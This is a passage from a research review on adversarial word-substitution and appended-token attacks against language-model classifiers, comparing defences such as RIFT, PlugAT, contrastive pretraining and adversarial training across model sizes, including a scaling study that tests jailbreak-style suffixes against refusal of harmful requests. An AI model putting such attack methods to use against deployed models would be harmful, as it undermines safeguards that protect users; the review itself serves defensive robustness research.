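When all texts are counted, S-GBT scores below GBM in every row and also below IBP for the CNN on IMDB. Much of the gap with GBM comes from S-GBT's lower clean accuracy, which was 79.4% for the CNN on IMDB, compared with 90.2% for GBM. If Bouri and Saoud left out misclassified texts without saying so, GBM's figures would need the same conversion, and S-GBT would then lead in every row except the CNN on IMDB.

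GBM looks like a good defence even without certificates. It kept or slightly improved clean accuracy on IMDB, and it beat FTML under PSO in every test. FTML did better under PWWS in three of the four tests, though neither GBM paper includes it.

Bouri and Saoud also report 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler for a BERT-based model on IMDB, compared with 45.3% for FreeLB++. The FreeLB++ figure comes from TextDefender, which set different limits on the attack. The GBM result is also hard to interpret because BERT was apparently frozen and GBM's penalty covers only the small network on top, so it does not limit how far a substitution can move BERT's output. A penalty on slopes may also flatten the scores that TextFooler relies on, and an attack that needs only the label would show how much of the 90.6% comes from that.

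## Does pretraining protect a classifier, and does fine-tuning undo it?

BERT is too deep for interval bounds to prove much about it, but pretraining gives it knowledge that a small network lacks. It learned to fill in hidden words across billions of words of text, so it was trained on "terrible" and "dreadful" in similar contexts before being fine-tuned on labelled reviews. One might expect this to make synonym swaps less damaging.

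Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against three types of classifier. Accuracy under attack was:

| Dataset | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 2.8% | 3.1% | 11.5% |
| AG News | 1.5% | 3.8% | 12.5% |
| Yelp | 1.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| IMDB | 0.0% | 0.3% | 13.6% |
| Fake news | 15.9% | 16.4% | 19.3% |

BERT did better on every text classification dataset, and on AG News the attack had to change 22.0% of the words to fool it, compared with 15.2% for the CNN. BERT had no clear advantage on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, where the attack cut its accuracy to 4.0% and that of two older networks to 3.5% and 5.1%. Garg and Ramakrishnan also found that BERT's advantage depended on the dataset. Under TextFooler, BERT was 69.5% accurate at telling subjective sentences from objective ones, compared with 58.5% for an LSTM. On MPQA, a small dataset of opinions, BERT was 36.2% accurate and the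 LSTM 48.5%.

These comparisons change the network's design along with its pretraining. The CNN and LSTM that Jin and colleagues attacked also started from GloVe vectors, a modest form of pretraining. In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) ran a more controlled test. They trained the same RoBERTa network from its pretrained weights and from random ones, then attacked both with TextFooler and a version of TextBugger that only swaps words.

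| Starting weights | AG News clean | AG News TextFooler | AG News TextBugger | BoolQ clean | BoolQ TextFooler | BoolQ TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 89.5% | 13.4% | 19.4% | 67.0% | 14.8% | 17.5% |
| Pretrained | 94.5% | 42.8% | 61.8% | 80.6% | 28.2% | 38.3% |

On AG News, pretraining cut TextFooler's success rate from 85% to 55% without any adversarial training.

The attack has to stay fixed in such comparisons, because even closely related papers report different accuracies for the same model. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, the ASCC paper, reports that an undefended BERT had 16.4% accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack. A later paper by some of the same researchers reports 38.1%. The gain from ASCC training is 54 points in the first paper and 37 in the second.

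### The randomly initialised layer

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into a classifier by adding a small network with random weights on top and training everything together. Raman and colleagues suspected that the random network damages the pretrained weights, because its early errors cause arbitrary updates to them.

They compared several ways to avoid the damage. One removes the larger of the two added layers, which has 768 × 768 weights. Another also removes that layer, but trains the remaining output layer first, then the whole model. A third adds no layers. It appends an unfinished sentence such as "This movie is" to the review and has RoBERTa fill the blank, as in pretraining, with "great" standing for a positive label. The table gives accuracy under the TextFooler attack.

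| Fine-tuning method | AG News | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Usual added layers | 42.8% | 28.2% |
| Larger layer removed | 46.7% | 37.4% |
| Output layer fitted first | 46.5% | 37.5% |
| Filling a blank, one prompt | 48.6% | 35.9% |
| Filling a blank, average of four prompts | 51.5% | 42.9% |
| Four prompts with adversarial training | 62.7% | 52.2% |

Clean accuracy hardly differed between the methods. The adversarial training in the last row moves the embeddings by a single gradient step and uses no synonym list. In the same experiments, FreeLB++, the winner of the TextDefender benchmark, reached 46.9% on AG News and 37.2% on BoolQ. Filling in blanks beat it on both without any adversarial training.

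Raman and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the match between filling blanks and the pretraining task, because the method gave no advantage when RoBERTa started from random weights. But with one prompt it did about as well as removing the larger layer, slightly better on AG News and slightly worse on BoolQ. The rest of the gain on BoolQ came from averaging over four prompts. The model did almost as well when the labels were names such as "jack" and "john", so the choice of answer words mattered little.

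### Forgetting during adversarial fine-tuning

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* that adversarial training makes a model forget more of its pretraining than ordinary fine-tuning does. Attacked inputs differ from the text the model was pretrained on, so training on them moves the weights further from their pretrained values. Adversarial training also tends to need several times as many passes over the data.

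They measured the drift as the L2 distance between the current and pretrained parameters, relative to the size of the pretrained parameters. This distance kept growing as they fine-tuned on IMDB with ASCC's training loss, and it ended up larger when they raised β, the weight on robustness in the loss.

However, a model's weights can change a lot without the model losing anything useful, and a small change to important weights can do a lot of damage. Dong and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and their method, RIFT (Robust Informative Fine-Tuning), compares the outputs of the pretrained and fine-tuned models instead of their weights.

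Let S be the vector that the model in training produces for a text, T the vector that a frozen copy of the pretrained model produces, and Y the correct label. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. RIFT tries to maximise

I(S; Y, T) = I(S; Y) + I(S; T | Y).

The first term on the right is large when S predicts the label, and minimising the ordinary classification loss raises a lower bound on it. The second term is large when S still predicts the frozen model's vector among texts with the same label.

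RIFT estimates the second term with a matching task. It takes N texts with the same label and checks how well the trained model's vector sᵢ for one text picks out the frozen model's vector tᵢ for that text from all N. The matching loss for text i is

−ln [ exp(f(sᵢ, tᵢ)) / (exp(f(sᵢ, t₁)) + … + exp(f(sᵢ, t_N))) ],

and ln N minus the average loss is a lower bound on I(S; T | Y). The score f passes both vectors through small trainable networks and divides the cosine of the angle between the results by 0.2.

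Suppose a batch has four negative reviews, and the cosine is 0.8 for the right match and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 for the others. The scores are 4, 2, 1.5 and 1, which give the right match a probability of 0.79 and a loss of 0.24. The estimate is 1.39 − 0.24 = 1.15. If the model had forgotten everything, all four candidates would be equally likely, so the probability would be 0.25 and the estimate zero.

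The matching loss is restricted to one label because it pushes the vectors of different texts apart. It would spread reviews evenly if applied to the whole dataset, which would conflict with training the classifier to gather them into two groups. When Dong and colleagues dropped the restriction, accuracy under attack fell by 0.7 to 2.2 points in all eight comparisons.

Each training step works as follows:

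1. RIFT picks a label and draws a batch of texts that have it.
2. For each text, it searches the convex hulls of the words and their synonyms, as ASCC does, for the mixture that most changes the current model's prediction. The search ignores the correct label, because attacks built from the label can leave clues that the classifier learns to exploit.
3. It runs the mixture through the model in training and the original text through the frozen model, which never learned to process mixtures.
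4. It updates the model on ASCC's loss plus α times the matching loss.

### What RIFT gained

Dong and colleagues compared RIFT with ASCC alone and with two older remedies for forgetting. One penalises the distance between the current and pretrained weights. The other, Mixout, randomly puts pretrained values back in place of current ones during training, here with probability 0.6. The attacks used the same synonym lists as earlier tests of ASCC, and the results for BERT were:

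| Training | IMDB clean | IMDB genetic | IMDB PWWS | SNLI clean | SNLI genetic | SNLI PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 89.2% | 40.1% | 19.4% |
| ASCC | 74.6% | 74.8% | 68.3% | 79.4% | 75.7% | 72.9% |
| ASCC, distance penalty | 76.6% | 73.9% | 69.1% | 78.4% | 75.2% | 72.6% |
| ASCC, Mixout | 77.8% | 75.4% | 68.8% | 79.3% | 76.3% | 73.2% |
| RIFT | 78.3% | 77.2% | 70.1% | 80.5% | 77.5% | 74.3% |

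RIFT beat ASCC under both attacks on both datasets, and did so again with RoBERTa, raising accuracy under the genetic attack from 70.3% to 73.5% on IMDB and from 82.6% to 83.5% on SNLI. The gains over ASCC range from 0.9 to 3.2 points. Any one of them could be sampling error on 1,000 test texts, but eight gains out of eight are unlikely to be chance. The size of the gain also depends somewhat on tuning. Under the genetic attack on IMDB, it falls from 2.4 points to 1.4 when α is 0.3 instead of 0.1.

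RIFT's effect on clean accuracy is less certain. ASCC's reported clean accuracy on IMDB, 74.6%, is lower than its accuracy under the genetic attack, which is impossible if both figures cover the same texts. The paper's test of different α values gives 78.1% for the same method, which would mean RIFT improved BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB by only 0.2 points. With RoBERTa, clean accuracy rose from 80.1% to 84.2%.

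Adversarial fine-tuning lowered BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB by 15 or 18.5 points, depending on which ASCC figure is right, and RIFT recovered at most 3.7 of those points. So forgetting probably explains only a small part of the drop, unless the matching loss prevents only a small part of the forgetting. Training RIFT took about 10 hours on an Nvidia A100 for IMDB and 40 for SNLI. Dong and colleagues did not test RIFT against an attacker with a different word list, and ASCC lost most of its protection under that condition in TextDefender.

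### Robust pretraining without labels

RIFT protects what the model learned in pretraining. Another option is a second round of pretraining that trains the model to ignore substitutions. Meng and colleagues did this with contrastive learning, which needs no labels and uses a matching loss like RIFT's.

For each text, the Geometry attack replaces words to push the text's vector away from its original position. BERT then trains to bring the original and altered vectors together and to keep both away from a queue of stored vectors from up to 32,768 other texts. A slowly changing copy of BERT produces the stored vectors so that they stay comparable during training. BERT is then fine-tuned on labelled data as usual, with or without adversarial training.

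The table gives TextFooler's success rates. Back-translation, in the second row, replaces the attack as the source of altered texts.

| Training | AG News | Yelp | IMDB | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.6% | 94.3% | 99.0% | 79.3% |
| Contrastive (back-translation), then ordinary | 84.6% | 91.6% | 96.6% | 76.8% |
| Contrastive (attack), then ordinary | 80.7% | 88.2% | 87.8% | 74.5% |
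| Adversarial fine-tuning | 25.1% | 52.4% | 75.3% | 16.5% |
| Contrastive (attack), then adversarial | 23.5% | 50.1% | 74.4% | 14.8% |

The extra label-free pretraining lowered the attack success rate by 5 to 11 points and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Adversarial fine-tuning with labels lowered it by 24 to 63 points, and combining the two lowered it by only one or two points more. Adversarial fine-tuning evidently teaches the model much of what it would learn from the extra pretraining.

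The gain also depended on pretraining on the task's own texts. When Meng and colleagues used DBpedia's encyclopedia entries instead of film reviews, TextFooler's success rate on IMDB was 95.7%, compared with 87.8% after contrastive learning on IMDB. They suggest that a much larger collection of unlabelled text would help, but they lacked the computing power to try it. They used eight graphics cards, and the attack took about two seconds per IMDB review. At that speed, one pass over the 25,000 training reviews takes about 14 hours.

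### PlugAT: training only an added module

In *PlugAT*, Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022) froze the weights of a fine-tuned BERT classifier and trained 9.9 million new parameters, compared with 109 million in BERT. The new parameters form extra vectors that the model processes alongside the text, like additional words. Five enter with the input, and 35 more enter the attention step of every layer. Removing the new parameters restores the original classifier exactly.

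PlugAT trains its module on perturbed embeddings much as FreeLB does, with two gradient steps per text. It also rejects perturbations that would harm accuracy on the original text. It compares the loss gradients on the original and perturbed texts, using only the last layer to save time. If the gradients point in opposing directions, learning from the perturbed text would raise the loss on the original, so PlugAT goes back to the previous step. This check raised clean accuracy on SST-2 from 91.5% to 92.6% but lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 21.5% to 20.8%.

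Training speed in the table is relative to PGD, which trains all the weights on multi-step perturbations.

| Method | SST-2 clean | SST-2 TextFooler | SST-2 speed | IMDB clean | IMDB TextFooler | IMDB speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.5% | 4.9% | – | 94.2% | 12.2% | – |
| PGD | 92.9% | 16.5% | 1× | 94.6% | 34.5% | 1× |
| FreeLB | 93.1% | 14.4% | 2.1× | 94.7% | 27.2% | 3.4× |
| InfoBERT | 92.1% | 18.3% | 1.3× | 95.2% | 32.4% | 1.2× |
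| PlugAT | 92.6% | 20.8% | 4.1× | 93.9% | 36.1% | 6.1× |

PlugAT's lead over PGD on IMDB is within sampling error, but PlugAT took about a sixth of the time and used less than a tenth of the trainable parameters.

Zheng and colleagues also moved modules between datasets. With a module trained on SST-2, a BERT fine-tuned on IMDB had 34.0% accuracy under TextFooler, nearly as much as with one trained on IMDB. Transfer from IMDB to SST-2 was weaker, with 10.3% accuracy. Both datasets contain film reviews, so these results don't show that a module would work on a different task.

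PlugAT provides only indirect evidence about forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning had already changed the weights that PlugAT freezes, and Zheng and colleagues did not run the same training with those weights unfrozen. They use "forgetting" to mean lost accuracy on unaltered texts.

### Adapters and low-rank updates since 2025

Recent fine-tuning methods often freeze most of a model's weights, mainly to save memory. LoRA, the best-known method, trains a small correction to each of the model's large weight matrices and stores it as the product of two thin matrices.

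In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of an additional round of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models on 12,000 examples to detect one type of biased text, then on 600 examples to detect another, and compared them with models fine-tuned only on the 600. With the extra round, the average success rate of TextFooler and A2T against BERT rose from 43.6% to 55.8% on gender bias, from 47.0% to 51.6% on political bias and from 49.0% to 51.5% on hate speech. RoBERTa became easier to attack in every sequence of datasets they tried. Clean accuracy changed by about two points at most, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would have missed the change in robustness.

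This fits the idea that more fine-tuning weakens the protection from pretraining, but Turbal and colleagues did not measure forgetting. Results with LoRA were mixed. On political bias, the extra round cut the attacks' success rate from 59.1% to 51.3% for Phi-2 and from 67.7% to 58.7% for Gemma 2B, but on hate speech it raised the rate for both. Those models are much larger than BERT, so LoRA may not be the reason their results differ from BERT's.

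Two papers combine adversarial training with such small updates. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) perturb the embeddings while training LoRA, adapters (small layers inserted into the network) or BitFit, which adjusts only the constants added in each layer. They report much larger gains for these methods than for full fine-tuning when training data is scarce and the test text is noisy. They also cite a 2025 evaluation by More in which LoRA withstood noise and adversarial changes better than full fine-tuning. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) trains a small low-rank module on classifiers and uses a pruned copy of the model to generate perturbations with little compute.

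Neither paper tests synonym attacks. Cohen and colleagues used word-level and character-level noise, and the other paper used random tokens and GCG, a gradient-based search for damaging token strings. Resistance to random noise is weak evidence of resistance to a search like TextFooler's.

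## Are larger models harder to fool with substitutions?

RoBERTa resisted substitutions much better with its pretrained weights than with random ones. Larger models usually learn more in pretraining, so they might resist substitutions even better. Ni, Sun and Liu (2024) tested this by training BERT models of four sizes with the same settings on Emotion, a dataset of 20,000 short texts that each express one of six emotions.

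The Reversible Jump Attack is a random sampler like MHA. At each step it proposes either changing one more word or restoring a changed one. Replacements must be among the candidates from both HowNet and a masked language model. The sampler favours versions that lower the correct label's probability and stay similar to the original. A second routine then restores words that the attack didn't need to change.

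| Model | Layers | Vector size | Attack success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Tiny | 2 | 128 | 99.9% | 5.7% |
| BERT Mini | 4 | 256 | 9.2% (probably a misprint) | 6.2% |
| BERT Small | 4 | 512 | 98.4% | 6.8% |
| BERT Medium | 8 | 512 | 97.5% | 7.0% |

The paper lists the same dimensions for Tiny and Mini, and for Small and Medium, so the table gives the dimensions of the released models instead. Mini's success rate was presumably close to 99%, like the others.

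The larger models resisted the attack only slightly better. It failed on about 0.1% of texts against Tiny and 2.5% against Medium. On texts averaging 19 words, it needed to change about 1.1 words against Tiny and 1.3 against Medium. The gain may already have levelled off, because in the paper's main experiment the attack failed on 2.7% of Emotion texts against DistilBERT, which is larger than Medium. All of these models are smaller than standard BERT. The attack nearly always succeeded, so these results can't show much about differences between models, and one dataset and one model family can't support a general claim about size.

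### Fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran a wider test in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned five sizes of Google's T5, six of Meta's OPT and two of Meta's Llama, then ran the Geometry attack against each model. The table gives attack success rates for ten of the thirteen models, rounded to whole percentages. MRPC is the paraphrase task, and DBpedia is the task with encyclopedia entries.

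| Model | IMDB | SST-2 | MRPC | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 60 million | 85% | 73% | 96% | 58% | 60% |
| T5, 770 million | 83% | 94% | 78% | 29% | 25% |
| T5, 3 billion | 64% | 84% | 87% | 21% | 13% |
| T5, 11 billion | 48% | 77% | 92% | 15% | 11% |
| OPT, 125 million | 23% | 16% | 22% | 26% | 28% |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 19% | 13% | 15% | 28% | 28% |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 16% | 10% | 13% | 24% | 21% |
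| OPT, 13 billion | 15% | 19% | 12% | 18% | 20% |
| Llama, 7 billion | 14% | 15% | 11% | 22% | 23% |
| Llama, 13 billion | 13% | 16% | 12% | 18% | 27% |

The paper's main IMDB table gives 66% for the largest T5, but that row matches the results reported elsewhere in the paper for an instruction-tuned version of the model. The correct figure for the plain model is probably the 48% also reported there.

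Larger T5 models were much harder to fool on the two tasks with many categories, but size hardly helped on MRPC, and on SST-2 the 770-million-parameter model was the easiest to fool. The largest OPT model has about a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, but it beat the smallest on four of five datasets by only eight to ten points. The larger Llama model did worse than the smaller one on three datasets.

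Model family mattered more than size on the three two-label tasks, where the smallest OPT was much harder to fool than the largest T5. Yang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that models like OPT and Llama, which use a single network to predict the next word, are more robust than T5, which has separate networks for processing the input and generating the output.

However, the attack may simply have worked badly on OPT and Llama. Meng and colleagues reported that it fooled an ordinary BERT on 86.2% of AG News texts. It fooled the smallest OPT, which is about BERT's size, on 26%. On IMDB, the attack changed 3.7% of the words against that OPT and 9.3% against the smallest T5. A white-box attack can fail because the gradients are unhelpful, as GBDA did against ASCC. A search that uses the model's scores would have shown whether this had happened.

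Training choices had smaller effects. LoRA changed the success rate by less than half a point in three comparisons with full fine-tuning on IMDB, which suggests it wasn't why Phi-2 and Gemma behaved differently from BERT after an extra round of training. Reducing the precision of the weights also made little difference.

Adding a classification layer to OPT, instead of having it write the label as a word, raised the attack's success rate on IMDB from 23% to 32% for the 125-million-parameter model. At 1.3 billion parameters, the difference disappeared. This agrees with Raman and colleagues' finding that an added layer can reduce robustness, but only for small models.

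Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests across many tasks, made T5 easier to fool at four of five sizes. For the 11-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate on IMDB rose from 48% to 66%. Yang, Zheng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this training included reviews like IMDB's and made the model better at identifying which words matter, which also helps an attacker find them.

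### Changed labels can hide a gain from size

An attack counts as successful even when a substitution has changed the correct label, so the attack success rate against a perfect classifier would be above zero.

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, measured how much this matters. They fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters and attacked them with TextFooler, BAE, PWWS, TextBugger and DeepWordBug, which misspells words. They counted an attack as successful only if it met three conditions:

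1. The model gave the wrong label.
2. GPT-4 judged that the original label still fitted the altered text.
3. A separate BERT detector did not recognise the text as an attack.

On MNLI, TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model, fell from 94.9% to 6%. By GPT-4's labeling, about 40% of the altered pairs needed a new label for three of the five attacks, and the share was higher for BAE. On AG News, between 11% and 32% of the altered texts needed a new label.

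The 6% is too favourable to the model, because Gupta and colleagues trained the detector on TextFooler's own examples and no attacker tried to get past it. They estimate that GPT-4's labels were wrong 10% to 20% of the time, and each test used only 100 texts. GPT2-XL has the same kind of architecture as OPT, so the 94.9% indicates that this architecture doesn't stop a search that uses the model's scores.

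The same study also tested the opposite skill, noticing a small edit that should change the answer. Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned T5 with 11 billion parameters, answered single test items well but much less often got a whole group of near-identical items right. Llama 2 and another newer model were less consistent on average. Larger size therefore doesn't reliably stop models from overreacting to harmless edits or missing important ones.

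### The scaling study

The most systematic study of model size, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), tests attacks that append a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), usually gibberish, to the text instead of substituting words. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned two families of models as classifiers, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). One attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose ten tokens. Another, BEAST, builds up a string of 25, and a baseline tries random tokens.

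They used six classification tasks. Two are ordinary tasks, detecting spam emails and labelling IMDB reviews. In two others, the model picks the more helpful or the more harmless of two chatbot conversations. The last two are artificial, and the model decides whether two passwords match or which of two words is longer. Besides classification, they tested whether instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models refuse harmful requests.

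Increasing size alone made models harder to fool on some tasks but not others. On IMDB, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted somewhat better on IMDB and on judging harmlessness, but not on spam. Robustness rose steadily with size only on refusing harmful requests, and the models tested on that task had already had safety training.

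Giving the attacker more computation had a much more regular effect. If ρ is the success rate and κ the computation spent on each text, the results roughly follow

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log₁₀ κ + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the task. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time. If a is 1, ten times the computation raises the rate to 53%, and if a is 0.5, to 26%. When Howe and colleagues measured the attacker's computation as a share of what the model's pretraining had cost, larger models often had a smaller a, though not on every task.

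### Adversarial training at different sizes

Each round of adversarial training started with an attack on the current model using 200 texts, and the results were added to a growing pool. The model then trained on 1,000 texts, drawn partly from this pool and partly from the original data, with recent and difficult attacks more likely to be chosen. The attack also became stronger each round. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved.

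The comparison across sizes used models whose adversarial training took 0.001% of the computation spent on pretraining. Every Pythia model was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens, so this share equals the computation for training on about 3 million tokens, though each token takes more computation in a larger model. On spam, an attack using a millionth of the pretraining computation succeeded 50% of the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time afterwards. With adversarial training fixed at 0.001% of pretraining computation, larger models in both families were harder to fool.

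Larger models needed fewer attack examples than smaller ones to reach a given level of robustness, but more total computation. They kept any robustness advantage they had at the start but did not increase it.

Howe and colleagues then measured how much computation an attacker needs per text to succeed 2% of the time as the defender uses more computation for training. At any given model size, the attacker has the advantage, because doubling the defender's computation less than doubled the amount the attacker needed. If the attacker's computation grew with the square root of the defender's, for example, the defender would have to use four times as much to make the attacker use twice as much.

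The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. The paper suggests that defenders of sufficiently large models might eventually come out ahead, but this extrapolates beyond the sizes tested. The two compute figures also cover different things, since the defender trains the model once and the attacker has to run the attack again for every text.

### Which findings could apply to synonym swaps

The uneven effect of size probably applies to word substitutions too, because the T5 results show it with real substitutions. The benefit of training on fresh attacks probably also applies, since Ivgi and Berant found it for BERT and RoBERTa. If larger models also need fewer substitution examples, they would spend less time on generating them, the slowest part of training, but each query to a larger model takes more compute. Nobody seems to have measured the net effect for synonym attacks.

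Extra attack computation should bring smooth gains only on long texts. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 can form about 10⁴⁷ strings, and a typical IMDB review has 10³¹ variants, so a longer search can keep finding new candidates. A nine-word SST-2 sentence has only six or seven permitted variants under Ivgi and Berant's rules, so more computation doesn't help once the attacker has tried them all.

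A TextFooler attack that makes 1,134 queries on a 215-word review would use roughly one three-millionth of the compute needed to pretrain a Pythia model, close to the share used by the attacks in the scaling study.

The measured balance between attacker and defender is much less likely to apply to word substitutions. A classifier can learn to ignore gibberish at the end of a text without losing any information, which may be why adversarial training reduced clean accuracy so little. Substitutions change the words that determine the answer, so a model that learns to ignore them can miss real changes in meaning.

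Training on appended tokens is unlikely to protect against synonym substitutions. Models trained against GCG resisted BEAST, which also appends tokens. Larger models kept most of their protection when the attacker inserted the tokens near the end of the text, but no model reliably resisted tokens placed at the start. If moving the tokens defeats the defence, replacing words probably would too.

### Prompted models as classifiers

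Many developers now classify texts by asking a general-purpose language model for the label, without fine-tuning it. The attacker may then see only the label. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, addressed this by asking the model how sure it was. Their attack requests several guesses at the label, then a confidence for each from "Lowest" to "Highest", and combines the replies into a score. It chooses up to five words at random, tries counter-fitted synonyms for each, and keeps a swap if the score falls.

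Llama 3 gave a negative score of 0.13 to a film review that praised "a refreshingly serious look at young women". Changing "refreshingly" to "blithely" raised the score to 0.33. Then changing "look" to "heed" raised it to 0.78 and switched the label to negative.

The table compares this attack, CEAttack, with two label-only attacks, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack, on 500 texts per dataset. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning.

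| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy | TextHoaxer success | SSPAttack success | CEAttack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SST-2 | 90.6% | 8.4% | 9.7% | 19.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, AG News | 61.6% | 19.4% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, StrategyQA | 60.2% | 24.7% | 29.7% | 45.7% |
| Mistral 7B, SST-2 | 87.9% | 16.1% | 14.1% | 17.9% |
| Mistral 7B, AG News | 66.0% | 26.4% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B, StrategyQA | 59.9% | 26.2% | 31.0% | 39.3% |

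These rates are far lower than TextFooler's usual results against BERT, but the attacks were also much weaker. CEAttack averaged about 22 queries per SST-2 sentence and 43 per AG News text, and its success rose when Formento and colleagues let it change more words or try more synonyms. Attackers who could see a model's scores did much better against newer models. In the tests of PURE, an undefended Qwen2.5 was no more robust to TextFooler than BERT on SST-2. Turbal and colleagues attacked political-bias detectors and succeeded more often against Phi-2 and Gemma 2B than against the far smaller BERT.

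Prompting also gave poor accuracy on ordinary AG News texts. Llama 3 classified 62% correctly, compared with about 94% for a fine-tuned BERT, so switching from BERT to prompting Llama 3 would reduce accuracy far more than these attacks did.

*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports that TextFooler succeeded on 93.75% of attempts against BERT, while no attack succeeded against RoBERTa or Flan-T5. But on the original texts, BERT's accuracy was 48% and the other two models' was 35%, all below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. RoBERTa labelled only 7 of 20 texts correctly, and seven failed attacks are consistent with a true attack success rate of up to 35%. Attacks would also never succeed against a model that gave every text the same label.

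### Texts built against a smaller model

All these attacks searched for texts that fool the model they queried. An attacker who can't send many queries to a large commercial model might instead look for texts that fool a small model and hope they also fool the large one. No published study appears to have tested this with synonym swaps against large language models.

Evidence from small models is mixed on whether attacks transfer from one model to another. Ni and colleagues report that over 80% of attacked Emotion texts still succeeded when exchanged between a BERT-type model and a small non-pretrained network. On IMDB, Si and colleagues found that most texts built against one BERT failed against another trained with a different random seed. The Emotion texts' shortness may explain the difference, since changing one word in a short text can remove most of the evidence for an emotion. Texts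 whose correct label has changed would also transfer to any good classifier, including a very large one, without revealing a weakness in it.

The large language models in these tests all date from 2024 or earlier. Formento and colleagues found that one of them, GPT-4o, was harder to fool with word substitutions than Llama 3 and Mistral, and better at stating its confidence. No published synonym-attack test seems to cover the frontier models of 2026. Many of those models reason at length before answering, and Howe and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zaremba and others suggesting that more computation during this reasoning reliably improves robustness. This has not been tested against synonym substitutions.
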